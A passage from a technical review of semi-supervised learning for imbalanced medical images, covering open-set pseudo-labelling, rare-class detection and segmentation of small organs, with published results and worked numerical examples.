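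The conflict check gives rare classes little protection. It uses the average loss on the current batch of labelled images, most of which belong to common classes, so a step that harms only a rare class can still pass.

### Using unknown diseases as extra training images

Li, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Realistic Semi-supervised Medical Image Classification*, tested a similar idea on imbalanced medical data. Their self-recalibrated training starts with 200 steps on labelled images only. The program then keeps a prototype of each known class, as SPLAL does, and measures the similarity $s_c$ between an unlabelled image and each prototype. The image enters training if

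$$\max_c s_c - \min_c s_c \ge \sigma$$

An extra loss pulls an unlabelled image's features towards the nearest prototype and away from the others. The image can then receive two pseudo-labels. One is the class of the nearest prototype, and the other is the ordinary classifier's prediction, if it passes a FlexMatch-style threshold for the predicted class.

This rule compares the most similar class with the least similar one, not with the second most similar. An image with a similarity of 0.80 to melanoma, 0.78 to mole and 0.10 to basal cell carcinoma would have a gap of 0.70 and could well be selected, even though its scores barely distinguish melanoma from mole.

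The experiments used three collections:

- **Skin lesions (ISIC-2019):** four lesion types were known and four unknown.
- **Retinal photographs (APTOS-2019):** the known classes were five grades of diabetic retinopathy, from healthy to severe. Li and colleagues added images of age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, as the unknown class.
- **Endoscopy (HyperKvasir):** the eight largest classes were known and the seven smallest unknown.

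The test sets had equal numbers of images from each known class. With the smallest share of labels, the accuracies were:

| Method | Skin lesions, 5% labelled | Retina, 5% labelled | Endoscopy, 1% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 62.8% | 49.3% | 84.0% |
| FixMatch | 64.9% | 51.8% | 86.2% |
| FlexMatch | 67.1% | 53.7% | 88.2% |
| OpenMatch, which filters out unknown classes | 64.3% | 46.8% | 82.4% |
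| Self-recalibrated training | 69.2% | 56.8% | 89.6% |

FlexMatch has no mechanism for unknown classes, yet it beat OpenMatch on all three datasets. On two of them, OpenMatch did worse than the baseline trained only on labelled images. Adding images of unknown classes lowered FixMatch's accuracy on the skin lesions by only half a point. Older methods lost up to five points.

In Li and colleagues' skin lesion results, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.2% for melanoma, from 47.6% to 54.4% for benign keratosis and from 77.2% to 81.2% for basal cell carcinoma, but fell from 86.0% to 80.8% for moles, the most common class. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off. Nearly all of the gain for melanoma came with the class-specific thresholds. The paper attributes these changes to its two corrections for class imbalance, but the starting values average 64.7%, the same score as a baseline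 that uses no part of the method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the method's other parts.

The retinal experiment shows the main risk of this approach. Deposits called drusen, a sign of macular degeneration, look much like the hard exudates of diabetic retinopathy, and Li and colleagues use this resemblance to enrich the retinopathy classes. In effect, the network learns to label some macular degeneration as diabetic retinopathy. The test sets contained only known classes, so the experiment could not measure how often the network would misdiagnose patients with macular degeneration.

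### A separate class for unknown images

Kareem, Lahoud and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning for Long-Tailed Medical Datasets*, try to recognise unknown images as such. Alongside the ordinary classifier, which gives class $k$ a probability $z_k$, they train a yes-or-no classifier for each known class. Its output $o_k$ is the probability that the image belongs to class $k$. The program combines the two into a target with one additional class, "unknown":

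$$r_k = z_k\, o_k, \qquad r_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_{k} z_k\,(1 - o_k)$$

Suppose the ordinary classifier gives a lesion a 60% probability of being a dermatofibroma and 40% of being a mole. If the yes-or-no classifiers return 0.9 for dermatofibroma and 0.3 for mole, the combined values are 0.54 for dermatofibroma, 0.12 for mole and 0.34 for unknown. But the dermatofibroma classifier was trained on few positive examples. If it returns only 0.4, the values become 0.24, 0.12 and 0.64, so a lesion from a known but rare disease looks unknown.

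To counter the imbalance, Kareem and colleagues train the network to arrange the average features of each class at equal angles, so that common classes can't crowd out rare ones. They also limit the size of the classifier's weights. With 25% of the images labelled, the results were:

| Dataset | Known classes: IOMatch | Known classes: new method | Unknown classes: IOMatch | Unknown classes: new method |
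|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | 82.7% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 77.2% | 79.2% | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 71.7% | 72.3% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

IOMatch, an earlier method, uses the same kind of combined target. On ISIC 2018, a model trained without unlabelled images reached 82.6% on the known classes, and adding the whole archive raised this by 1.5 points. The new method still got most images from unknown classes wrong. Kareem and colleagues write that the rarer classes improved, but they don't report accuracy for each class, and a rise of one or two points in overall accuracy could come entirely from the common classes.

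### Telling a rare disease from an unknown one

A rare known disease and an unknown disease often both get low confidence. To see what a filter does with them, take the original two-class example, with nine healthy images for every diseased one, and add an unknown disease with an average damage score of 1.5. The program rejects every image whose highest probability is below 0.80. The last two columns show the results if it first subtracts the log prior:

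| Images | Rejected | Labelled diseased | Rejected, prior subtracted | Labelled diseased, prior subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8% | 0.3% | 33% | 5% |
| Known disease | 51% | 21% | 33% | 62% |
| Unknown disease | 44% | 10% | 46% | 42% |

Without the correction, the filter rejects cases of the known disease more often than cases of the unknown one. Subtracting the prior reverses this, but 42% of the unknown cases then enter training labelled as the known disease. No threshold on this score can fully separate the two groups, because their scores overlap.

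Research on fully labelled data has found the same confusion. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that detectors of unknown images perform much worse after training on imbalanced classes, and suggests that they mistake rare classes for unknown ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) also describes the opposite error, in which detectors assign unknown images to common classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, November 2025) still describes frequent false positives and low accuracy on rare classes.

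Measuring an image's distance from the known classes instead of the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) explain in *MARVEL* that the features of a rare class are sparse and lean towards those of common classes, which makes the distances unreliable. Their system uses three classifiers, one for common classes, one for rare classes and one for a balance of the two, plus a fourth that only decides whether an image is unknown. On retinal, skin and colorectal tissue images, they report reductions of 8%, 13% and 37% in FPR95, a measure of the false positive rate.

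FPR95 is usually the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones. A detector can reach that 95% while rejecting every image of a rare class. In HAM10000, for example, a filter could reject all 115 dermatofibromas and all 142 vascular lesions and still keep more than 97% of the images. A filter for pseudo-labels therefore needs a separate acceptance rate for each known class. MARVEL trains on fully labelled images and a collection of unrelated outliers, so its results don't show how well it would filter a hospital archive with few labels.

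Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, address prevalence and unknown classes together. Their network spreads the known classes evenly around a central point and moves uncertain images towards that point. It calculates uncertainty from the evidence $e_c$ that it finds for each of $C$ classes:

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_{c}(e_c + 1)}$$

With seven classes, the uncertainty is 1 if there is no evidence for any class and 0.1 if the evidence adds up to 63. Images of a rare known disease could also have little evidence and drift towards the centre. Yuan and colleagues reduce this risk by using the same number of labelled images for each class. A hospital could do this only if it found enough cases of each rare disease. The method improved on earlier ones by up to 3.25%, but only on everyday photographs and house numbers.

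The program could also sort the unknown images into new classes. *MedXplore* (2026) does this for medical images, but it assumes that the total number of classes is known in advance, which is usually not the case for an unsorted archive.

Experts could also label some of the rejected images, as in BoostMIS. Suppose the archive in the last example has 9,000 healthy images, 1,000 with the known disease and 200 with the unknown one. Without the prior correction, the filter would reject about 1,290 images. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about 54 healthy images, 39 with the known disease and 7 with the unknown one.

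## Pixel-level pseudo-labels for small and rare structures

The pseudo-labels discussed so far each describe a whole image. In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or a tumour by labelling each pixel, or each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent in a CT or MRI scan. One scan can supply millions of pseudo-labels. Class sizes also differ far more than in the classification datasets. Wang and Li (2023) report in *DHC* that in Synapse and AMOS, two collections of abdominal scans, the largest class has more than 500 times as many voxels as the smallest.

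### Voxel accuracy and the Dice score

Suppose a scan has 10 million voxels and an adrenal gland fills 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. A model that labels every voxel "background" is 99.9% accurate and misses the gland completely. Researchers therefore report the Dice score of each organ:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of organ voxels the model finds, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of other voxels it wrongly assigns to the organ. Dice is the same as the F1 score, and correctly labelled background doesn't affect it. The model above scores 0%. A model that finds 6,000 of the gland's voxels and adds 2,000 false ones scores 67%, although its accuracy is barely higher, at 99.94%. Some papers instead report intersection over union (IoU), which is $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, or 50% here.

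The same small error lowers Dice more for a small organ than for a large one. If a model's outline of a cube-shaped organ is shifted by one voxel along one axis, Dice is 97.5% for a cube 40 voxels wide and 87.5% for one 8 voxels wide. Small organs also have a larger share of their voxels on the surface, 58% in the smaller cube compared with 14% in the larger one.

Low prevalence is a bigger obstacle in segmentation than in classification. If the adrenal glands fill about one voxel in 1,000, a calibrated model that judged each voxel on its own would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to assign an adrenal label at a confidence threshold of 0.95. For a disease that affects one image in ten, the required ratio is 171. A voxel could be 50 times as typical of the gland as of the background and still get a confident background label. Real networks also use the surrounding voxels. Just above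 a kidney, where the adrenal glands lie, the gland might fill a tenth of the space, which would lower the required ratio to 171.

### Teachers, students and paired networks

Most semi-supervised segmentation methods use two copies of a network. In Mean Teacher, a "student" trains in the usual way, and a "teacher" provides the pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

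$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the teacher averages the student's weights over roughly the last 100 training steps. This smooths out random fluctuations, but the teacher soon reproduces errors that the student makes consistently.

Co-training uses two networks that start from different random weights. In the common version, cross pseudo supervision, each network trains on the other's most probable class at every voxel. The two networks are meant to make different mistakes and correct each other.

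Pseudo-labels near organ boundaries can pass a confidence threshold and still be wrong. *Anatomy-Aware Pseudo-Labels and Homotopy-Annealed Hausdorff Supervision for Semi-Supervised Pancreas Segmentation* (Kheyrkhah, Saleknia and colleagues, 2026) examined the pseudo-labels of a co-training method on CT scans of the pancreas. The confidence threshold, a low 0.65, admitted 86% to 91% of the voxels in a thin shell around the organ's true surface, but only about 80% of those labels were correct. The two networks tended to make the same errors, so checking whether they agreed would not have caught them.

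Small organs can disappear altogether. Rahman, Kumar and Maass (2026), in *ExiST*, published in November 2026, call this "pseudo-label extinction". If the teacher misses a gallbladder, all its voxels get the label "background", usually with high confidence. For each of them, the slope of the student's loss with respect to the gallbladder logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big[-\log p_0\big] = p_k$$

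where $p_0$ is the probability of background and $p_k$ that of gallbladder. The slope is positive, so training lowers the gallbladder logit until the probability is close to zero. If the student's weights feed back into the teacher, the teacher misses the organ in more scans.

In an experiment on AMOS, Rahman and colleagues deliberately removed the gallbladder from the pseudo-labels and marked its voxels as background. The gallbladder's Dice score fell from 36.5% to 1.0%. The mean over all 15 organs fell from 37.4% to 29.7%, about three times what the loss of the gallbladder alone would cause, so scores for other organs must have fallen too. A higher confidence threshold can't prevent this because the wrong labels have high confidence, and neither can extra weight on gallbladder labels, because the missed voxels are labeled as background.

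### Weights for size and for difficulty

DHC, which Wang and Li published in 2023, is a co-training method that weights the classes differently in its two networks. The first network's weights depend on class size:

$$w_k = \frac{\log P_k}{\max_i \log P_i}, \qquad P_k = \frac{\max_i N_i}{N_k}$$

$N_k$ is the number of voxels with pseudo-label $k$. Suppose there are 5 million voxels for the background, 200,000 for the liver, 50,000 for the stomach, 10,000 for the aorta and 1,000 for an adrenal gland. The weights are then 0, 0.38, 0.54, 0.73 and 1. The logarithm keeps the differences between weights moderate, so the liver's weight is more than a third of the adrenal gland's even though the liver has 200 times as many voxels.

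The zero weight for background may matter as much as the high weight for small organs. When pseudo-labels wrongly mark a missed organ as background, the zero weight keeps those errors out of this network's cross-entropy loss. This removes much of the pressure on the network to stop predicting that organ altogether.

Size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The stomach has five times as many voxels as the aorta but a much lower Dice score, which Wang and Li put down to its being hollow. The second network therefore weights classes by how poorly it segments them in the labelled scans:

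$$w_k = w_{\lambda,k}\, d_k^{1/5}$$

The first factor adds up $1 - \text{Dice}$ over the last 50 training steps. The second, $d_k$, compares how much the organ's Dice score fell during those steps with how much it rose, so organs the model learns slowly get a higher weight. The small exponent on $d_k$ limits its influence, so an organ with 32 times the $d_k$ of another gets only twice the weight.

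Wang and Li use different weights because two networks with the same weights become too alike to correct each other. They cite a result about averaged predictions. For squared error, the error of the average prediction equals the networks' average error minus the variance of their predictions. If two networks give an organ voxel probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their average squared error is 0.34, but the error of the averaged prediction, 0.5, is 0.25. DHC averages its two networks' predictions when it segments new scans.

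The Synapse experiment used 20 training scans, four of them labelled, and six test scans. The Dice scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Organ | No class weights | Size weights in both networks | Difficulty weights in both | One of each (DHC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 91.1% | 75.7% | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| Stomach | 31.3% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 36.9% |
| Aorta | 41.9% | 70.1% | 59.5% | 67.9% |
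| Gallbladder | 35.9% | 40.3% | 58.9% | 66.0% |
| Oesophagus | 0.0% | 23.5% | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| Right adrenal gland | 0.0% | 32.2% | 22.6% | 31.4% |
| Left adrenal gland | 0.0% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Mean of all 13 organs | 33.6% | 43.4% | 42.8% | 48.6% |

Without weights, the networks failed to segment three organs. Size weights fixed this but reduced the stomach's score by two-thirds. Using different weights in the two networks gave the best average, but different weights don't always help. When Wang and Li paired size weights with those of another method, SimiS, the mean was 41.9%, lower than with size weights in both networks.

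### Corrections borrowed from classification

Wang and Li also added several corrections from image classification to cross pseudo supervision. The mean Dice scores were:

| Method | Synapse, 10% labelled | AMOS, 2% | AMOS, 5% | AMOS, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross pseudo supervision | 22.0% | 31.8% | 41.1% | 54.5% |
| with DebiasPL | 21.0% | 31.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |
| with Adsh (adaptive class thresholds) | 22.8% | 30.3% | 40.3% | 54.9% |
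| with CReST | 26.6% | 34.1% | 46.6% | 60.7% |
| with SimiS | 25.1% | 36.9% | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| DHC | 31.6% | 38.3% | 49.5% | 64.2% |

CReST and SimiS, which emphasise rare classes, carried over fairly well, but DebiasPL and the adaptive thresholds made little difference. One possible reason is that DebiasPL's subtraction is too weak for an organ the network has stopped predicting. If the average prediction is 95% background and 0.01% adrenal gland, subtracting half the log of the average prediction multiplies the odds of adrenal gland against background by about 97. A missed voxel with an adrenal probability of 1 in 100,000 would still have a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. The correction is also the same everywhere in the scan, although an adrenal gland is far more likely above a kidney than in the pelvis.

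Distribution alignment also carries over to pixel-level pseudo-labels, with mixed results. *Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation with Co-Distribution Alignment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same formula as the class-specific alignment for skin lesions described earlier, but applies it to both networks in a co-training pair. Each network then trains on the other's corrected labels, but only where the confidence exceeds the current average for that class.

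The researchers tested the method on frames from eye surgery videos with increasingly detailed labels. With 25 classes and 49% of the frames labelled, it reached a mean IoU of 64.8%, compared with 58.4% for cross pseudo supervision. With eight classes and 12% of the frames labelled, both methods scored about 72%. On ACDC, a set of heart MRI scans, cross pseudo supervision had the higher Dice score, and they concluded that alignment didn't work well enough there.

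### Semantic Class Distribution Learning

Weights and alignment act on the loss or the predictions. In March 2026, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Class Distribution Learning for Debiasing Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, argued that the bias also affects a network's internal features, where small organs drift towards large ones. Their method, SCDL, is a module that researchers can add to an existing segmentation network. It has four parts:

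1. Each class $c$ gets a "proxy", a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ that represents the typical features of that class.
2. One loss pulls the features $z$ of each small image region towards the proxies, in proportion to $P(c \mid z) = \text{softmax}_c(\cos(z, \mu_c))$.
3. A second loss makes each proxy more similar to the features that probably belong to its class than to the rest. It averages over classes, so an adrenal gland counts as much as the liver.
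4. To tie each proxy to the right organ, the program blanks out everything but that organ in the labelled scans, averages the resulting features, and pulls the proxy towards this average, called an anchor.

The proxies also feed back into the network as additional input to its decoder, the part that draws the mask.

The second step is only weakly selective, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and the formula has no factor to magnify differences. With 13 organs, a region whose features match one proxy exactly and are unrelated to the others would get a probability of only 18% for the right class. The loss therefore also pulls the region towards the 12 wrong proxies.

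In Synapse, four organs account for 83.7% of all organ voxels and the other nine for 16.3%. In AMOS, five account for 81.9% and ten for 18.1%. Su and colleagues added SCDL to three methods that already correct for imbalance: DHC and two versions of GA, which adjusts the loss gradients in favour of rare classes. Labels covered 20% of the training scans in Synapse and 5% in AMOS. The last two columns below average the published changes for five large organs (liver, spleen, both kidneys and stomach) and for all the others:

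| Dataset and base method | Mean Dice without SCDL | With SCDL | Change, five large organs | Change, other organs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse, DHC | 47.9% | 50.7% | +4.1 | +2.0 |
| Synapse, GA-MagicNet | 66.0% | 66.8% | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Synapse, GA-CPS | 66.3% | 67.5% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| AMOS, DHC | 48.7% | 50.4% | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| AMOS, GA-MagicNet | 59.2% | 62.2% | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| AMOS, GA-CPS | 50.9% | 61.6% | +15.1 | +8.5 |

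SCDL raised the mean in all six cases, but in four of them the large organs gained more than the others. Results for small organs were mixed. With DHC on Synapse, the right adrenal gland rose from 19.4% to 32.1%, but the gallbladder fell from 60.3% to 52.8% and the pancreas from 27.8% to 24.0%. With GA-CPS, the left adrenal gland rose from 57.4% to 62.4%, while the oesophagus fell from 40.2% to 38.7%. These figures are evidence that SCDL improves segmentation in general, but weak evidence that it reduces the bias against small organs.

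Results for single organs in Synapse also vary widely between studies. Su and colleagues report a Dice score of 50.0% for the oesophagus with DHC, whereas Wang and Li, who developed DHC, reported 13.2%. Both studies used four labelled scans and six test scans.

The labelled anchors seem to contribute more than the proxies. With GA-CPS on Synapse, the proxies alone raised mean Dice by 0.5 points and increased the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces from 5.4 to 6.2. Adding the anchors raised Dice by another 0.7 points and reduced the distance to 3.3.

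### Pasting labelled regions into unlabelled scans

Another way to give a rare class correct labels is to copy it from a labelled image. In *Accuracy Improvement of Semi-Supervised Segmentation Using Supervised ClassMix and Sup-Unsup Feature Discriminator*, Mano, Saito and Hotta (2026) cut regions of randomly chosen non-background classes out of labelled images and paste them, with their true labels, into unlabelled images. The older ClassMix pastes regions that the model has outlined, so it can't supply a class that the model misses. Mano et al. also train a second network to tell the features of labelled and unlabelled images apart, while the main network learns to make them indistinguishable.

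On lung CT images of COVID-19 patients, with nine labelled images, the IoU scores were:

| Class | Share of pixels | Labelled only | FixMatch | UniMatch | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-glass opacity | 2.1% | 25.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% | 37.3% |
| Consolidation | 4.5% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FixMatch segmented no consolidation in any of the five runs, although the same network segmented it moderately well when trained only on the labelled images. Consolidation is twice as common as ground-glass opacity, a fainter clouding of the lung, so class size can't fully explain this failure. FixMatch must have assigned the consolidation pixels to ground-glass opacity or background.

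Pasting alone raised the score for ground-glass opacity by 6.3 points over UniMatch, a later FixMatch-style method, and the second network alone raised it by 6.8. Neither helped with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Mano and colleagues suggest pasting effusion only where it could plausibly occur. The nine labelled images may also contain too little effusion to copy.

Kheyrkhah and colleagues cut a block from the surface of a labelled pancreas, rather than a whole class, and paste it into an unlabelled scan. One block covers about 23% of the training crop but replaces about 61% of the pseudo-labels near the organ's surface with true labels. This addresses errors that both networks share, which no threshold or class weight can correct.

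### Rules based on anatomy

The next two corrections depend on an organ's shape or size, so they have no equivalent in classification. The pancreas is a single connected structure, so Kheyrkhah and colleagues relabel as background any detached fragment less than half the size of the largest piece, regardless of confidence. Of the rejected fragments, 11.2% were real pancreas, sometimes because the edge of a crop had cut the organ in two. With both corrections and a loss that penalises distant errors more heavily, their method reached a Dice score of 84.6% on a standard pancreas dataset with 12 labelled training scans and 20 test scans, compared with 81.8% for the co-training method they started from.

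ExiST uses the expected volume of each organ. It first trains three networks on the labelled scans alone and freezes them. A new network then learns from the pseudo-labels on which two of the frozen networks agree with at least 90% confidence. Because the frozen networks never train on pseudo-labels, the student's errors can't feed back into them. If the accepted volume of an organ is less than a quarter of its median volume in the labelled scans, the program treats the organ as "unresolved". The background voxels of that scan then get a set of permitted labels $\mathcal{S}$ instead of a single one, with the loss

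$$-\log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{S}} p_c$$

Suppose the student assigns a voxel probabilities of 70% for background, 20% for gallbladder and 10% for liver. With an ordinary background label, the slope of the loss with respect to the gallbladder logit is 0.20, so training lowers the logit. If the set contains background and gallbladder, the slope is −0.02, so training raises the logit slightly. The loss does not distinguish between classes in the set, so the student has to learn the difference from the labelled scans and from scans in which the frozen networks found the organ.

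The rule is conservative. The program excludes a layer one voxel deep on each side of every boundary, so a flat gland measuring 3 by 10 by 20 voxels would keep only 24% of its volume and count as unresolved even if every label were right. A surgically removed gallbladder would also count as unresolved. In both cases the student loses some correct background labels but isn't trained on any false ones as a result.

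ExiST reached a mean Dice score of 77.1% on Synapse with 20% of the scans labelled and 75.9% on AMOS with 5% labelled, well above SCDL's results. Part of this lead may come from other choices, such as processing the scans at a finer resolution and choosing training crops so that every organ appears equally often. The method also uses labelled validation scans to decide which organs' pseudo-labels to trust, and Synapse has four of these scans, as many as it has labelled training scans.

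Rules like these work for organs whose number and approximate size doctors know in advance, but not for tissue types on a microscope slide or for tumours, which may be absent, tiny or scattered.

### Wrong masks on tissue slides

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the outlines of glands in images of colon tissue. UniSemAlign, which Thai, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *UniSemAlign*, published in April, uses the pathology encoder UNI and compares each image region with two descriptions of each class. One is a learned prototype, and the other comes from a model that has learned to match pathology images with text. The program adds both similarities to the logits of the ordinary decoder:

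$$S_{\text{fuse}} = S_{\text{decoder}} + 0.1\, S_{\text{prototype}} + 0.1\, S_{\text{text}}$$

The similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, so together they can change the difference between the gland and background logits by at most 0.4. That is enough to move a prediction from 50% to 60%, but not to turn a confident background label into a gland label that passes the starting threshold of 0.7. Any larger benefit has to come from how the two comparisons change the network's features during training.

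On the GlaS dataset with 10% of the images labelled, the two comparisons raised Dice only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.2%. Replacing a general-purpose encoder with UNI raised it more, by about 1.8 points.

*CoDiR* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, August 2026) changes the masks directly. A Mean Teacher network outlines the glands, and a diffusion model, a network that learns to reconstruct data from noise, redraws the parts where the teacher's confidence is low. The diffusion model learns what gland masks look like from the labelled images, of which GlaS has only eight or nine at the 10% setting. CoDiR adds some noise to the teacher's mask, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and keeps the result only for pixels below a confidence threshold of between 0.60 and 0.75.

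On GlaS, this raised Dice from 81.0% to 87.3%. Two further steps that combine and weight the labels by confidence raised it to 88.1%, matching UniSemAlign. On CRAG, which has larger and less regular glands, CoDiR scored 89.8% and UniSemAlign 88.6%. Neighbouring pixels help here because a break in a gland's outline is easy to recognise from its surroundings. But the method keeps every confident prediction, so a gland that the teacher labels as background with 95% confidence stays missing.

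Neither paper reports results by class, and both tasks distinguish only glands from background, so they can't show whether the corrections help with rare tissue. *A dual-consistency semi-supervised learning method for histopathology image segmentation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a breast cancer dataset with five classes, including dead tissue and immune cells. Its method encourages the coarse and fine layers of a network to agree. With 30% of the images labelled, it reached a Dice score of 79.3%, compared with 78.1% for the best earlier method. The paper reports only this overall score. If it is a plain average over the five classes, one class could have a Dice score of 40% while the other four average 89%.
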